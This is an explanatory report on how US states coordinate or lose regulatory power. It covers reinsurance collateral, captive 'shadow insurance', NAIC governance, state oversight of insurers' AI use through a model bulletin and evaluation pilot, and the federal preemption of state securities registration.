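The second deadline came from a covered agreement, a treaty-like pact on insurance rules that the US Treasury and the US Trade Representative can negotiate with foreign governments. This one concerned the collateral that states required from foreign reinsurers. A German reinsurer that took on $100 million of an American insurer's claims traditionally had to keep $100 million in the United States, where the insurer could reach it if the reinsurer did not pay.

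Foreign reinsurers had objected for years to the collateral that states required from them. The NAIC's 2011 revisions let commissioners accept less collateral from financially strong reinsurers, but about a third of the states had not adopted them six years later. On 22 September 2017, the United States and the EU signed an agreement that gave states five years to abolish the collateral requirement for qualifying EU reinsurers. In return, the EU would not require American insurers to have a local office and would accept US calculations of a group's capital. An agreement with the UK followed in 2018.

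The NAIC adopted a matching model law in June 2019 and made it an accreditation standard from September 2022, sooner than the usual four years would have allowed. According to JD Supra, the federal timetable required the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office to start reviewing state laws by March 2021, beginning with the states whose insurers bought the most reinsurance. NCOIL, an association of state legislators, urged every state to act before losing its powers.

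The NAIC (2021) reported that 39 jurisdictions had the law in June 2021, but only 13 had the detailed regulation that went with it. By April 2022, the law firm Troutman Pepper (2022) counted about 48 with the law and 38 that had adopted or proposed the regulation. All 56 jurisdictions had both by the deadline of 22 September 2022.

The difference from agent licensing lies largely in the condition for avoiding preemption. Gramm-Leach-Bliley let California keep its own rules and still escape preemption as long as 29 other jurisdictions complied, whereas under the covered agreement each state risked preemption of its own law whatever the others did. Large, strict states seem much more likely to comply when the condition applies to each state separately.

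It also left the states with less to decide. They avoided preemption by enacting a rule whose main terms federal negotiators had already settled, and the NAIC warned them to follow its text exactly. The states still supervised reinsurers but could no longer demand full collateral. The agreement replaced collateral with other safeguards, including a minimum of $250 million in capital, so the new rule was not simply a lower standard.

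### How life insurers escaped their home states' rules

The clearest race to the bottom in US insurance involved captive reinsurers, subsidiaries that life insurers set up in states or countries with lighter rules. After 2000, states required larger reserves for certain life policies, and insurers considered the new amounts excessive.

Suppose an insurer's home state requires a reserve of $100 million for a group of policies, but the insurer expects to need only $60 million. It sets up a captive in a lenient state and pays it to take over the policies' risks. The home state treats the policies as reinsured and lets the insurer remove the $100 million liability from its accounts. The captive holds $60 million in ordinary assets and covers the remaining $40 million with a bank's letter of credit or a promise from the parent company. This frees $40 million for the group to use elsewhere, although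 it still owes policyholders the same benefits. If claims come to $80 million, $20 million of them may be backed only by the group's own promise.

Koijen and Yogo (2016) show in *Supplement to "Shadow Insurance"* that three kinds of contract can all produce the same result. In two of them, the insurer keeps control of the assets.

*Shadow Insurance* (Koijen and Yogo, 2016), the economists' main study of the practice, traced reinsurance from the companies that sell policies to "shadow reinsurers", affiliates that had no credit rating and faced less regulation. Life insurance and annuity liabilities with these affiliates grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012. The insurers that used them held half of the market, and they passed 25 cents of every dollar they insured to these affiliates in 2012, up from 2 cents in 2002.

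Ordinary reinsurance spreads risk by moving it to another company. But an earlier version of the paper, *Shadow Insurance* (2014), found that all of the decade's growth in life and annuity reinsurance took place within insurance groups, which suggested that its main purpose was to save on capital and tax. Retirement Income Journal's *Shedding Light on Shadow Reinsurance* lists Vermont, South Carolina, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands among the places insurers used.

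In a staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Koijen and Yogo estimated the danger by adjusting insurers' accounts for the liabilities they had moved to captives. The adjustment cut risk-based capital, a measure of capital relative to an insurer's risks, by 53 percentage points, equivalent to three steps on a credit rating scale. It also made the estimated probability of default 3.5 times as high. These estimates depend on how well the captives could have paid, which outsiders found hard to judge because captives published little about their finances.

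Harrington (2014), in a paper hosted on the life insurers' association's website, sets out the opposing view that captives corrected a mistake, because the stricter rules forced many insurers to report reserves well above the economic value of their obligations. Koijen and Yogo also accept that shadow insurance could lower the cost of issuing policies and make the retail market more efficient.

Both accounts can be partly right. The reserve rules may well have been too strict, but changing them openly for everyone would have been a better remedy. With captives, the relief depended on which regulator a company chose. Vermont gained fees and jobs from captives, while most of the policyholders who would suffer from a failure lived elsewhere. Accreditation did not stop this, because its standards for state laws exempted captives, so a state could stay accredited for its ordinary insurers while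 offering lighter rules to their subsidiaries.

New York tried to stop the practice. In June 2013 its Department of Financial Services published an investigation that found at least $48 billion of such deals among New York-based life insurers and their affiliates. The superintendent, Benjamin Lawsky, called for a national moratorium on new deals, but the other states did not agree. New York had no authority over what Vermont allowed a captive to hold.

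The NAIC chose to regulate captives instead of banning them. Its rules now require safer assets behind part of the reserve and acceptable security for the rest. It also extended the accreditation standards to captives that reinsure the life policies at the centre of the dispute. The extension took effect in January 2016, well over a decade after the growth began, and exempted policies issued before 2015 that insurers had reinsured by the end of 2014. The NAIC has also planned to cover captives that reinsure long-term care insurance, but as of January 2026 it had not set a date.

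In 2017 states began using a new method of calculating reserves that relies more on each insurer's own experience, which made captives less attractive for new life policies. But life insurers have since moved large amounts of business to reinsurers in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, some of them affiliates. The states' accreditation standards do not bind regulators there. In 2025 the NAIC responded with a guideline that requires insurers to test whether the assets behind certain large reinsurance deals would cover the claims.

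### Who controls the NAIC?

The NAIC is a private non-profit association, yet its decisions can change what the law requires. To be accredited, states must make insurers follow the NAIC's accounting manual, including later revisions that the accreditation committee adopts. Changes to such manuals can take effect without the years of notice that a new model law receives. A legislature that has written the manual into its statutes may therefore never vote on the next edition. As a partial safeguard, Indiana's insurance department must submit a report before it applies a new version of an NAIC document, according to the department's report on the NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2022).

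Commissioners also decide on accreditation in closed meetings. The NAIC says it does this because the files contain confidential information about states and insurers. That is a good reason to withhold some documents, but a weaker one for keeping the whole discussion from the legislators whose laws are under review.

Much of the association's income comes from the insurance industry, which raises a different concern. But insurers cannot easily use these payments to influence the NAIC, because the payments are compulsory. To be accredited, states must make multi-state insurers file their accounts with the NAIC, which charges a fee for each filing. The fee resembles a tax whose rate the commissioners set without a legislature's approval.

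Insurers objected to the size of the reserves held by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) in 2005, when its budget for the next year was $59.3 million, according to Insurance Journal (2005). The budget has since nearly tripled, before adjusting for inflation. In comments on the 2026 budget, NAMIC, an association of mutual insurers, again raised concerns about the growth of the NAIC's fees and assets. The NAIC replied that it needed the money for technology projects its members had requested and for prudent reserves.

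Some ties to industry go beyond filing fees. State commissioners sit on the board of NIPR, the national registry of insurance agents, with the head of an agents' association and a NAMIC representative who works for the insurer Nationwide. NIPR processes licences and does not write solvency rules, so this is limited evidence of industry influence over policy. But NIPR's growth brings the NAIC money, which gives the commissioners a financial interest in a service they run with the industry.

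The NAIC generally defends itself by pointing out that its members are public officials and that it publishes its budget and invites comments. It asked for written comments on its 2027 budget proposal, which has revenue of $191.5 million, by 11 November 2026 and scheduled a public hearing for 1 December. The NAIC also stresses on its *Budget* page that each state's regulator keeps the final decision on regulation and enforcement. That is true in law, and the market conduct model shows that states can refuse. States have less freedom in practice on solvency, where a legislature that rejects an NAIC standard puts its insurers at risk of 30 extra examinations.

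## What have insurance commissioners achieved on AI?

Insurance commissioners have persuaded about half the states to adopt a common text on AI, and twelve states have tried out a common set of questions for insurers. Very little public evidence exists on whether either has changed how insurers treat customers. The commissioners' work is the closest existing test of coordinated state AI regulation, but an easy one, because they already had a joint staff and long experience working together.

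### A bulletin built on existing law

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a Model Bulletin on insurers' use of AI. A bulletin is a regulator's notice explaining how it interprets the law and what it expects of companies. Under the model, insurers should keep a written programme for AI systems that make or support decisions in regulated work such as pricing, claims and underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms). The programme should make senior managers responsible to the board and set out how the insurer tests its models, monitors them in use and checks vendors of models or data. The bulletin encourages insurers to test for bias but does not prescribe a particular test.

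The legal duties come from older statutes on unfair trade practices, claims handling, corporate governance, property and casualty rates, and market conduct. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association, lists these statutes in a letter that the NAIC (2026) published with the papers for an August meeting. An insurer that unlawfully refuses a claim breaks the claims law whether an employee or a program made the decision.

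Because the bulletin rests on existing law, a commissioner can issue it without the legislature, and a later commissioner could withdraw it just as easily. *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026) points out that the bulletin carries no authority of its own and deliberately leaves "bias" and "harm" undefined. The bulletin refers instead to "adverse consumer outcomes", meaning decisions that hurt a consumer and violate existing insurance standards. States that disagree about what counts as unfair discrimination can therefore adopt the same text without resolving their disagreement.

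States adopted the NAIC's model bulletin on AI quickly at first, but adoption then slowed almost to a stop. The latest map found from the NAIC (2026), dated 1 May 2026, lists 25 jurisdictions (24 states and the District of Columbia). Of these, 21 adopted the bulletin by the end of 2024, four followed in 2025, and none did in the first four months of 2026. The bulletin still spread faster at first than the NAIC's model law on data security, which took more than eight years to reach 28 jurisdictions. The map records only that a state acted on the subject, and the NAIC warns that it has not checked whether each state adopted every element of the model.

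The map shows four more states with rules of their own. The remaining 22, including Florida and Ohio, have neither a bulletin nor their own rules. Insurers in those states must still obey the older statutes, but their regulators have not issued a bulletin telling them what AI records to keep.

### Where Colorado and New York go further

Four states have their own rules, and three of them acted before the NAIC did. Texas issued a bulletin on third-party data in 2020, California issued one on racial bias in 2022, and Colorado's regulation took effect three weeks before the NAIC's vote. New York issued its circular letter after the vote, in July 2024.

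Colorado and New York differ most from the bulletin in substance. Both address external data, meaning information about a person, such as shopping habits or court records, that does not come from the traditional insurance application.

| | States with the Model Bulletin | Colorado | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Guidance on existing law | Regulation under a 2021 statute | Guidance on existing law |
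| Scope | AI in regulated insurance practices | External data, and models that use it, in life insurance and, since October 2025, car and health insurance | External data and AI in underwriting and pricing |
| Testing for bias | Encouraged | Insurers must document their testing | Insurers should test before use and look for fairer alternatives |
| Regular reports to the regulator | No | Yes | No |

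Suppose a life insurer buys a score based on shopping and court records, and uses it to decide which applicants can skip a medical examination. Out of 1,000 applicants from each of two racial groups, it lets 800 from one group skip the examination and 600 from the other. (Insurers seldom record race, so they usually have to estimate it from names and addresses.)

In Connecticut, which adopted the bulletin, the insurer should have a written programme that covers the score, and the gap between the groups matters if it breaches existing law. In Colorado, the insurer must also report to the regulator on how it governs such data. The state's 2021 statute treats the outcome as unfair if the score correlates with race and disadvantages one group more than the difference in insurance risk can justify.

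New York's letter sets out a sequence of steps:

1. The insurer checks whether the score has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. Here the second group's rate is only 75% of the first group's.
2. If it does, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the difference, such as a proven link between the score and early deaths.
3. If there is a good reason, the insurer still searches for another variable or method that would meet its business needs with less effect on the group.

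If another score let 780 and 720 applicants skip the examination and predicted deaths about as well, New York would expect the insurer to change its method. The Model Bulletin does not require insurers to look for such an alternative. But the duties under New York's rules, Colorado's rules and the Model Bulletin do not conflict. An insurer could run New York's test in every state, send Colorado its reports and keep one written programme for all states.

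### Four exhibits for examining an insurer

Examiners need questions to ask insurers, in addition to a bulletin on what insurers should prepare. In 2025 the NAIC's working group on big data and AI proposed a set of questions that state regulators may use, called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. The group has since renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). It is not a certification or a rating, and it creates no new law.

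Version 5.0, from late August 2026, has four exhibits:

- **Exhibit A** measures how much AI the insurer uses. For each area of work, from marketing to reinsurance, the insurer counts its AI systems and the models that directly affect consumers or have a material effect on its finances. It also hands over an inventory of models and explains how it rates their risk.
- **Exhibit B** covers the insurer's AI programme, as a narrative or a checklist. The insurer describes the board's role, how it tests its own and vendors' systems, whether a person takes part in decisions, and whether it cut staff when it introduced a system.
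- **Exhibit C** deals with individual high-risk models. The insurer gives each model's purpose, limits and supplier, the date of its last test, and any action regulators have taken over it.
- **Exhibit D** lists 25 kinds of data, including income, criminal convictions, social media and voice analysis. The insurer says how a model uses each one and whether it comes from a vendor.

A regulator can stop after Exhibit A if the insurer uses little AI, or only AI that poses little risk. This saves both of them work, but insurers set their own criteria for calling a model high-risk, and an insurer with lenient criteria would have fewer models to describe in Exhibit C. The inventory in Exhibit A is a partial safeguard, since the regulator can see which models the insurer rated as low-risk and ask why.

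### The pilot in twelve states

California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin began testing the tool in March 2026, in a pilot due to run until September. Eight of them had adopted the Model Bulletin, California and Colorado had their own rules, and Florida and Louisiana had neither. Regulators could therefore ask the same questions without having adopted a common text on AI.

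Each state chose its own companies, generally insurers based there. The law firm Bressler (2026) reported in April that states expected to contact one to ten companies each, with a few states contacting more than ten. The total could be anywhere from about a dozen to well over a hundred. Since regulators did not choose the companies at random, the companies' answers cannot show how insurers in general use AI.

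State regulators shared what they learned nearly every week, although the NAIC's (2026) pilot plan called for monthly meetings. Some states built the tool into examinations they had already scheduled, while others sent it as a separate questionnaire, and each state could change or add questions. According to NAIC (2026) papers for a July meeting, some states had not yet sent any inquiries because they were waiting for their examinations to begin.

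Most of the lessons regulators have reported are about the questions themselves. Companies were unsure whether to count whole systems or the models inside them, and which financial effects were "material". Version 5.0 defines these terms more precisely and adds questions about explaining a model's decisions and overseeing vendors. Companies' answers about their AI are confidential, and the public updates describe them only in general terms.

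Insurers had objected to the pilot before it started. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) describes a joint letter of December 2025 in which the insurers' trade groups complained that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies. It also had no fixed duration, and regulators could apparently penalise companies for what they disclosed. The groups wanted participation to be voluntary and the answers to be used only to improve the tool.

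They got part of this. The pilot got an end date, and some regulators assured companies that they would not use it to check compliance, according to Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. But states relied on their power to examine insurers and could make participation mandatory. The firm advised its clients to treat a request as the early stage of an examination.

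ACLI made more detailed objections in its letter of July 2026. It wanted regulators to leave out generalised linear models, a long-established statistical method that insurers use in pricing, for example to estimate how a driver's age affects the chance of an accident. ACLI argued that these models are transparent and that regulators already oversee them. The working group kept them in, reasoning that they too can cause unfair discrimination, but gave them separate columns so that a regulator can set them aside. This seems a sensible compromise, because a transparent model can still produce unfair prices.

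ACLI also asked the working group to drop Exhibit D as burdensome and to let companies give several states the same submission. The working group kept Exhibit D. Under version 5.0, an insurer can point to answers it has already given another state, and the regulator "may accept" them if they are still current. That would reduce duplicate work, but no state would have to rely on another's judgement. Accreditation spares insurers repeated financial examinations much more reliably than this provision would spare them duplicate submissions.

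The working group planned to publish two more drafts and put version 7.0 to a vote at the NAIC's autumn meeting in November 2026. It is unconfirmed whether that vote took place, so it would be premature to call the tool an adopted NAIC standard. Even if the NAIC adopted it, each state would be free to decide whether to use it.

### A registry for vendors

Many insurers buy their models and data from the same few suppliers. A commissioner can question insurers about a vendor's score, but they may not know how the vendor built it, and each may have to pass the same questions on to the vendor. A second NAIC working group has therefore drafted a framework under which vendors would register with regulators. The draft covers pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, which includes car and home policies.

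The group received eleven comment letters, and the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026) summarizes their main themes. Commenters objected that vendors would have to certify compliance they cannot control, since an insurer can misuse a lawful score. They questioned whether registration would really be voluntary if insurers faced restrictions on using unregistered vendors' products. They also wanted an objective definition of the "material change" that a vendor would have to report, and complained that the framework duplicated existing state filings.

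Confidentiality may be the hardest problem, because each state would protect a vendor's filings differently. Insurers had similar worries about the NAIC's planned portal for reporting cyberattacks. After the NAIC had a cybersecurity incident itself in the summer of 2026, the committee's chair asked for a security review before the portal project continued.

The working group hoped to have the vendor framework ready for possible adoption in the autumn. A registry would address duplicate work more directly than the evaluation tool does, since a vendor could answer in one filing the questions that regulators now put to each of its customers. That would work only if states accepted a common filing, and the draft's critics already doubt that they would.

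### Would a model law do more?

In 2025, the NAIC's working group discussed the next steps towards a model law on AI (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2025), before Colorado's commissioner called for one. NCOIL, the state legislators' association, did not wait for the commissioners and drafted its own model act on insurers' use of AI the same year, so states could eventually have to choose between two models.

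A statute could settle questions the bulletin leaves open, such as whether insurers must test for bias and what they must do about the results. Colorado, New York and the bulletin states also differ most on these questions. The commissioners would have little leverage over a legislature that disagreed, because new accreditation standards have to relate to solvency. A law on biased pricing would not fit that requirement well, so states might adopt it as slowly as they adopted the market conduct model.

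Rules that treat AI as a financial risk fit much better. California, acting alone, will require insurers to assess how AI and other risks could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026).

States that share the bulletin have begun to add to it. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported on 4 December that Connecticut had proposed requiring insurers to conduct ongoing tests of the AI they use in underwriting and claims, and to have a way to halt unauthorised actions by AI systems. The pilot plan expressly left states free to add such duties. If other states write their own versions, the bulletin will cover a shrinking share of what insurers must do.

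Federal pressure has not stopped the commissioners' work. On 7 December 2025, Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, defended the states' coordinated supervision as "necessary, effective and consistent with federal law" and warned that preventing it would hurt consumers. Four days later, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at a single national framework for AI. The pilot still began on schedule three months later, and the participants included Republican-led states such as Florida, Iowa and Louisiana.

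### Has any of this changed what insurers do?

The NAIC's surveys give the broadest picture of insurers' AI use, but they cannot show what effect the bulletin had. Its reports, published between 2022 and 2025, cover 193 car insurers, 194 home insurers, 161 life insurers and 93 health insurers. It found that 88% of the car insurers, 70% of the home insurers and 58% of the life insurers used AI or machine learning, planned to use it or were exploring it. In the health survey, 84% already used it, and nearly a third of the companies did not regularly test their models for bias.

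The NAIC surveyed car, home and life insurers before it adopted the bulletin, and surveyed health insurers only once afterwards. The answers are also self-reported. The surveys are good evidence that AI is widespread in insurance and that bias testing is not universal, but they don't measure how testing or harm to consumers has changed over time.

Outside the surveys, the evidence comes mostly from conversations. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group in August 2026 that insurers' most consistent answer about governance is that a human is in the loop. When Ommen asked whether he was seeing written procedures, Imsirovic said that most of his information came from conversations and that he had not seen much documentation, though AM Best does not formally collect it. This is not encouraging, because the bulletin's central requirement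 is a written programme.

Human review may not be a good measure of consumer protection anyway. At a committee meeting the next day, Florida's commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, described a health insurer that had compared its usual claims process with an almost fully automated one. The automated process was more accurate and produced better outcomes, yet most people he discussed it with still preferred substantial human involvement. By counting human reviewers, regulators would learn how far insurers meet that preference, but not whether they decide more claims correctly.

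Researchers could compare states that adopted the bulletin with those that did not, but the comparison might miss a real effect. An insurer with customers in both Connecticut and Georgia will probably write one AI programme for the whole company, so any improvement would reach Georgia too. Regulators could learn more by following the same insurers over time and comparing their error rates, denied claims and successful appeals before and after a change in their AI controls. The evaluation tool has questions about how insurers find and correct errors, but none of its four exhibits requires insurers to report these figures.

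## Why did Congress take part of securities regulation away from the states?

Congress took the registration of most large securities offerings away from the states in 1996. A company raising money across the country could face more than fifty separate reviews, and forty years of drafting uniform state laws had not produced a single review. The states kept their powers against fraud. They also kept the registration of many small offerings, though the SEC removed part of that role in 2015.

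### Disclosure and merit review

Kansas passed the first comprehensive securities law in 1911. Companies had to register securities with the state before selling them, and the people who sold them needed a licence. Such statutes became known as "blue sky laws", after promoters whose shares were supposedly backed by nothing but blue sky. Campbell (2016), in *The Role of Blue Sky Laws After NSMIA and the JOBS Act*, reports that 23 states had followed Kansas within two years, most by copying its statute. By 1933, 47 of the 48 states had passed a blue sky law without a federal deadline.

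It is less certain how much fraud there was for the laws to stop. According to Campbell's earlier article, *The Insidious Remnants of State Rules Respecting Capital Formation*, the law professors Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller found the usual story of rampant fraud unproven and explained the laws as a product of rivalry between interest groups.

A disclosure law lets a company sell its shares, however poor or overpriced, once it has published the facts about its business and its offering. Under merit review, an official also decides whether the terms are fair to investors, and can refuse an offering because, for example, the brokers' commission is too high or the founders paid too little for their own shares. In December 1980, Massachusetts at first barred its residents from buying shares in Apple's initial public offering because the price was too high relative to the company's earnings.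 Critics of merit review like to cite this case, but a fair test would also count the worthless shares that examiners kept out.

Most states chose some form of merit review. Congress chose disclosure in the Securities Act of 1933 but did not displace the state laws, and the Act's savings clause listed the state powers it left in place. According to Warren, in *Reflections on Dual Regulation of Securities*, Congress legislated largely to fill gaps that states could not fill because their authority stopped at their borders. For the next six decades, a company could satisfy the SEC by disclosing that its shares were risky and expensive, and a state examiner could then bar their sale in that state for the same reason.

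### From the Uniform Act of 1930 to the Uniform Act of 2002

The lawyers whom states appoint to draft uniform state laws completed their first securities act in 1930. Only a few states adopted it, and the drafters withdrew it in the 1940s.

Their second attempt, in 1956, did much better. Seligman, in *The New Uniform Securities Act*, counts 37 jurisdictions that adopted it at some time, in whole or in part. California and New York, where much of the industry is based, kept their own statutes. The 1956 Act introduced registration by coordination. A company sent the states its federal papers, and its state registrations normally took effect at the same time as the federal one. But each state could still decide for itself whether an offering was fair, and the SEC found in 1997 that about 40 states still reviewed offerings on their merits.

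Louis Loss and Edward Cowett, who drafted the 1956 Act, did not think federal preemption was "even remotely practicable", as Warren quotes them. They thought the only hope for simpler rules was uniformity and coordination. Only a few states adopted the revised act of 1985, because regulators and industry disagreed on several basic issues.

Seligman was the chief drafter of the next version, which the uniform law commissioners approved 47 to 1 in 2002. By then Congress had preempted some of the most disputed state powers, and Seligman thought this made agreement on the rest easier. About 20 jurisdictions have enacted the 2002 Act. The others still have older uniform acts or statutes of their own.

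Even the text of the 2002 Act lets states differ. States set their own fees, and the drafters offered optional wording where the interested groups could not agree. One disagreement was about variable annuities, which are insurance contracts whose payments depend on investments. Life insurers wanted them excluded from the definition of a security, as they already were in 37 jurisdictions, but NASAA wanted them included so that its members could act against misleading sales. The drafters put two words in brackets for each legislature to keep or delete. A salesperson who misleads a customer about a variable annuity can therefore face the securities regulator in one state and only the insurance commissioner in another.

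### What the 1996 Act took and what it left

The bill Congress first considered, in 1995, went much further than the eventual law. It would have ended state control over all offerings except those confined to a single state. NASAA's president testified against it, and the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, declined to endorse preemption. Campbell believes state regulators' lobbying persuaded Congress to narrow the bill, which became the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996. A congressional report on the legislation still described the existing rules as in many instances "redundant, costly, and ineffective".

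The Act works through a definition. If something is a "covered security", a state may not require its registration, impose conditions on its offering documents or judge its merits. There are four kinds:

| Kind of offering | Can a state review it before sale? | Can a state require a notice and a fee? |
|---|---|---|
| Securities listed on a national exchange | No | No |
| Mutual funds | No | Yes |
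| Sales to "qualified purchasers", as the SEC defines them | No | Yes |
| Certain offerings exempt from federal registration, mainly private ones under the SEC's Rule 506 | No | Yes |
| Most other offerings | Yes | Yes |

The states can still investigate and prosecute fraud in all these cases. For most covered securities, they can also require a notice filing, essentially a copy of what the company has already sent to the SEC.

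States lost less over listed companies than the table suggests, because 46 of them had already exempted such companies from registration. Warren objected more to the ban on notices and fees for listed securities. He wrote that Congress had "blindfolded the states" and cut off money they used to protect investors. He called the category of qualified purchasers "phantom preemption" because Congress had left the SEC to define the term and nobody could tell how much power the states would lose. The SEC proposed a definition in 2001 but never adopted it.

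The Act divided investment advisers by size. States supervised advisers that managed up to $25 million, and the SEC generally supervised larger ones. Congress partly reversed this preemption in 2010, when it raised the line to $100 million and returned many mid-sized firms to the states so that the SEC could concentrate on the largest advisers.

### One offering before and after 1996

Suppose a company in Ohio makes sensors for farms and wants to raise $4 million by selling shares to people in ten states. In 1995 it could use Regulation A, a federal exemption for offerings of up to $5 million. It would proceed roughly as follows:

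1. The company files an offering statement with the SEC, whose staff check what it discloses.
2. It applies to register in all ten states. Since the offering is exempt from full federal registration, it cannot use registration by coordination. It needs registration by qualification, which requires more documents.
3. One state asks for a clearer account of the risks, another objects to the price the founders paid for their shares, and a third caps the brokers' commission. After each change, the company sends amended papers to the SEC and the other states.
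4. The company sells in each state once that state has cleared it. It may give up on the slowest ones.

If a company raising $4 million in ten states spends $15,000 per state on work and fees, it pays $150,000, or 3.75% of the money raised. A company raising $100 million in the same states would also pay $150,000, but that would be only 0.15% of its offering. Multiple state reviews mainly burden small companies because the cost hardly depends on the size of the offering.

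In 1997 the sensor company could avoid the state reviews by using Rule 506. It would send ten notices and pay ten fees, but it would not have to wait for a state examiner. In practice it would sell only to "accredited investors", who at the time needed an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, and it could not advertise. To sell shares to ordinary farmers who used its sensors, it would still need Regulation A and ten state reviews.

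In Campbell's view, this left the system upside down, because large listed companies now faced one set of rules while small companies faced more than fifty. One argument for keeping state review of small companies' offerings is that the SEC is more likely to miss a local offering. That argument is weaker for an offering in ten states, and the cost of complying with ten reviews depends little on how closely the SEC is watching.

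### Joint reviews that companies rarely used

NASAA had tried to make multi-state registration cheaper before 1996. It drew up a common form for small offerings, known as SCOR, and later set up a coordinated review for public share offerings. Forty-three jurisdictions had adopted the SCOR programme or its form by 1996, and all but two of the eligible jurisdictions eventually took part in the coordinated review.

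Few companies used the programmes, so the number of states that join one is evidently a poor measure of its success. When Campbell asked ten states for their figures around 2000, Iowa had received four SCOR filings in three years and Indiana two in 32 months. In 2014, nine of those states received one filing in total. Companies had completed only 17 offerings through the coordinated review for flotations by late 1999, and they filed one between 2012 and 2014.

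Many small companies chose Rule 506 instead. In a sample from 2008 to 2010, about 79% of offerings of up to $1 million under the SEC's main group of private-offering exemptions used Rule 506, although they were small enough for a different rule that left state review in place. For offerings between $1 million and $5 million, the share was 92%. The companies usually sold only to accredited investors, who may have been about 5% of the population. Campbell takes this as evidence of how badly they wanted to avoid state registration. It probably is, but selling only to accredited investors also spared them some federal disclosure duties, so avoiding state registration cannot have been their only reason.

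Companies nearly stopped using Regulation A. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2012 that companies had filed 116 Regulation A offerings in 1997 and 19 in 2011. The SEC cleared 56 in 1998 and one in 2011. People GAO interviewed cited several causes: the cost and time of meeting each state's requirements, the SEC's own filing process, the kind of investors companies wanted, and the greater appeal of other exemptions.

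GAO could not say whether the states' attempts to streamline registration had worked. Several state officials told GAO that they had not used regional reviews or SCOR for Regulation A because so few companies filed. Campbell says the states were the reason companies did not file. Both explanations can be true, since officials get little practice with a joint procedure that companies avoid.

### The second round, from 2012 to 2016

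Congress had ordered GAO's study in the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012. The same law allowed a new version of Regulation A for offerings of up to $50 million. It also let the SEC preempt state registration for sales to a "qualified purchaser" and again left the SEC to define that term.

In December 2013 the SEC proposed to use this power. Three months later NASAA adopted a new coordinated review for Regulation A. A company would file once, and lead examiners would gather the states' comments and deal with the company on their behalf. If the application had no deficiencies, the review would generally take no more than 21 business days. According to NASAA (2015), 49 jurisdictions, including 46 states, had joined by February 2015. Groundfloor Finance, the first company to use the review, was cleared on 30 January by every state it had applied to, and two more multi-state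 offerings were under way. William Beatty, then NASAA's president, told the SEC that preemption was now unnecessary as well as unlawful.

The SEC adopted a narrower version of its proposal in March 2015. It split Regulation A into two tiers and left Tier 1, for offerings of up to $20 million, under state review. For Tier 2, up to $50 million, it defined a qualified purchaser as anyone offered or sold the securities. In exchange, Tier 2 companies had to publish audited accounts and regular reports, and an ordinary investor in unlisted shares could spend no more than 10% of income or net worth, whichever was greater, on an offering.

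Monica Lindeen, Montana's state auditor, and William Galvin, who oversees securities regulation in Massachusetts, sued the SEC. They argued that "qualified" buyers must meet some standard, such as wealth or experience, so the definition could not cover every buyer. In *Lindeen v. SEC* (2016), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the challenge. Congress had told the SEC to define the term, and the court considered it reasonable for the SEC to limit how much people could invest instead of restricting who could invest.

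The states' reading of the word was the more natural one. The court deferred to the SEC under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, so a court might examine the SEC's reading more closely in a new case. The outcome could still be the same, because the Supreme Court accepted that Congress can expressly let an agency define a term, as Congress did here.

### Did coordination come too late?

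The timing hurt the states. Critics had attacked the cost of multiple registration since at least the mid-1980s, and Congress had acted on the complaint in 1996. NASAA introduced its fastest procedure only after the SEC had published its proposal, and two months before the SEC decided, the procedure had cleared one company. Beatty would have had a much stronger case if he could have pointed to five years of successful reviews.

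An earlier start might not have been enough. In the first eleven months of the new rules, companies filed 37 offerings under Tier 1 and 25 under Tier 2 that were small enough for Tier 1. Two in five of the companies with a choice therefore accepted audits and continuing reports when they could have gone through state review. By June 2016 the states had received only ten applications for coordinated review of Tier 1 offerings. These figures are small and come from the first year, and some companies may have chosen Tier 2 to impress investors. But the figures suggest that companies found even a quick joint review less attractive than no state review.

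The states also had little to gain from Congress by coordinating. Insurance commissioners could avoid preemption by meeting a federal condition, but Congress set no such condition for securities regulators. The 1996 Act ordered the SEC to report on how uniform state rules had become, which at most hinted at such a condition. No level of uniformity would have guaranteed that the states kept their power to register offerings.

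Merit review made the problem worse because it required examiners to judge whether a price was fair, which leaves more room for disagreement than checking whether a company has disclosed the facts. Examiners can fairly easily accept one another's disclosure checks, but a state that believes in its own standard of fairness will be reluctant to defer to a more lenient state.

### Where Campbell and Warren agree

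Campbell wants Congress to end state registration. He argues that fifty reviews raise the cost of capital and protect nobody, because federal law already requires companies to disclose all material facts and both levels of government can punish fraud. He wants the states to move their registration staff to enforcement, where states may have an advantage because they are closer to the people involved. He does not expect the SEC to end what remains of state registration, because it has been reluctant to preempt state law.

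Warren defended dual regulation in a 1984 article, arguing that state and federal rules together had built the confidence on which the capital markets depended. He also argued that two filings are duplicative only if two officials read them, a point missing from Campbell's argument. The SEC leaves many registration statements unreviewed, so a state examiner may be the only official who studies an offering closely.

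By 2000 Warren conceded that the 1984 article "did not prove particularly persuasive", and proposed instead that states leave the registration process and give up merit review. Companies would notify states of their offerings, and states would make it a crime to skip the notice or break the federal registration rules. Investors could also sue.

Warren and Campbell agreed that states should stop registering securities and should pursue wrongdoers, but they disagreed about who should decide this. Warren considered the 1996 Act unconstitutional and wanted the states to redesign their own role, which they have so far not done. Campbell expected that the states would never give up their power voluntarily.

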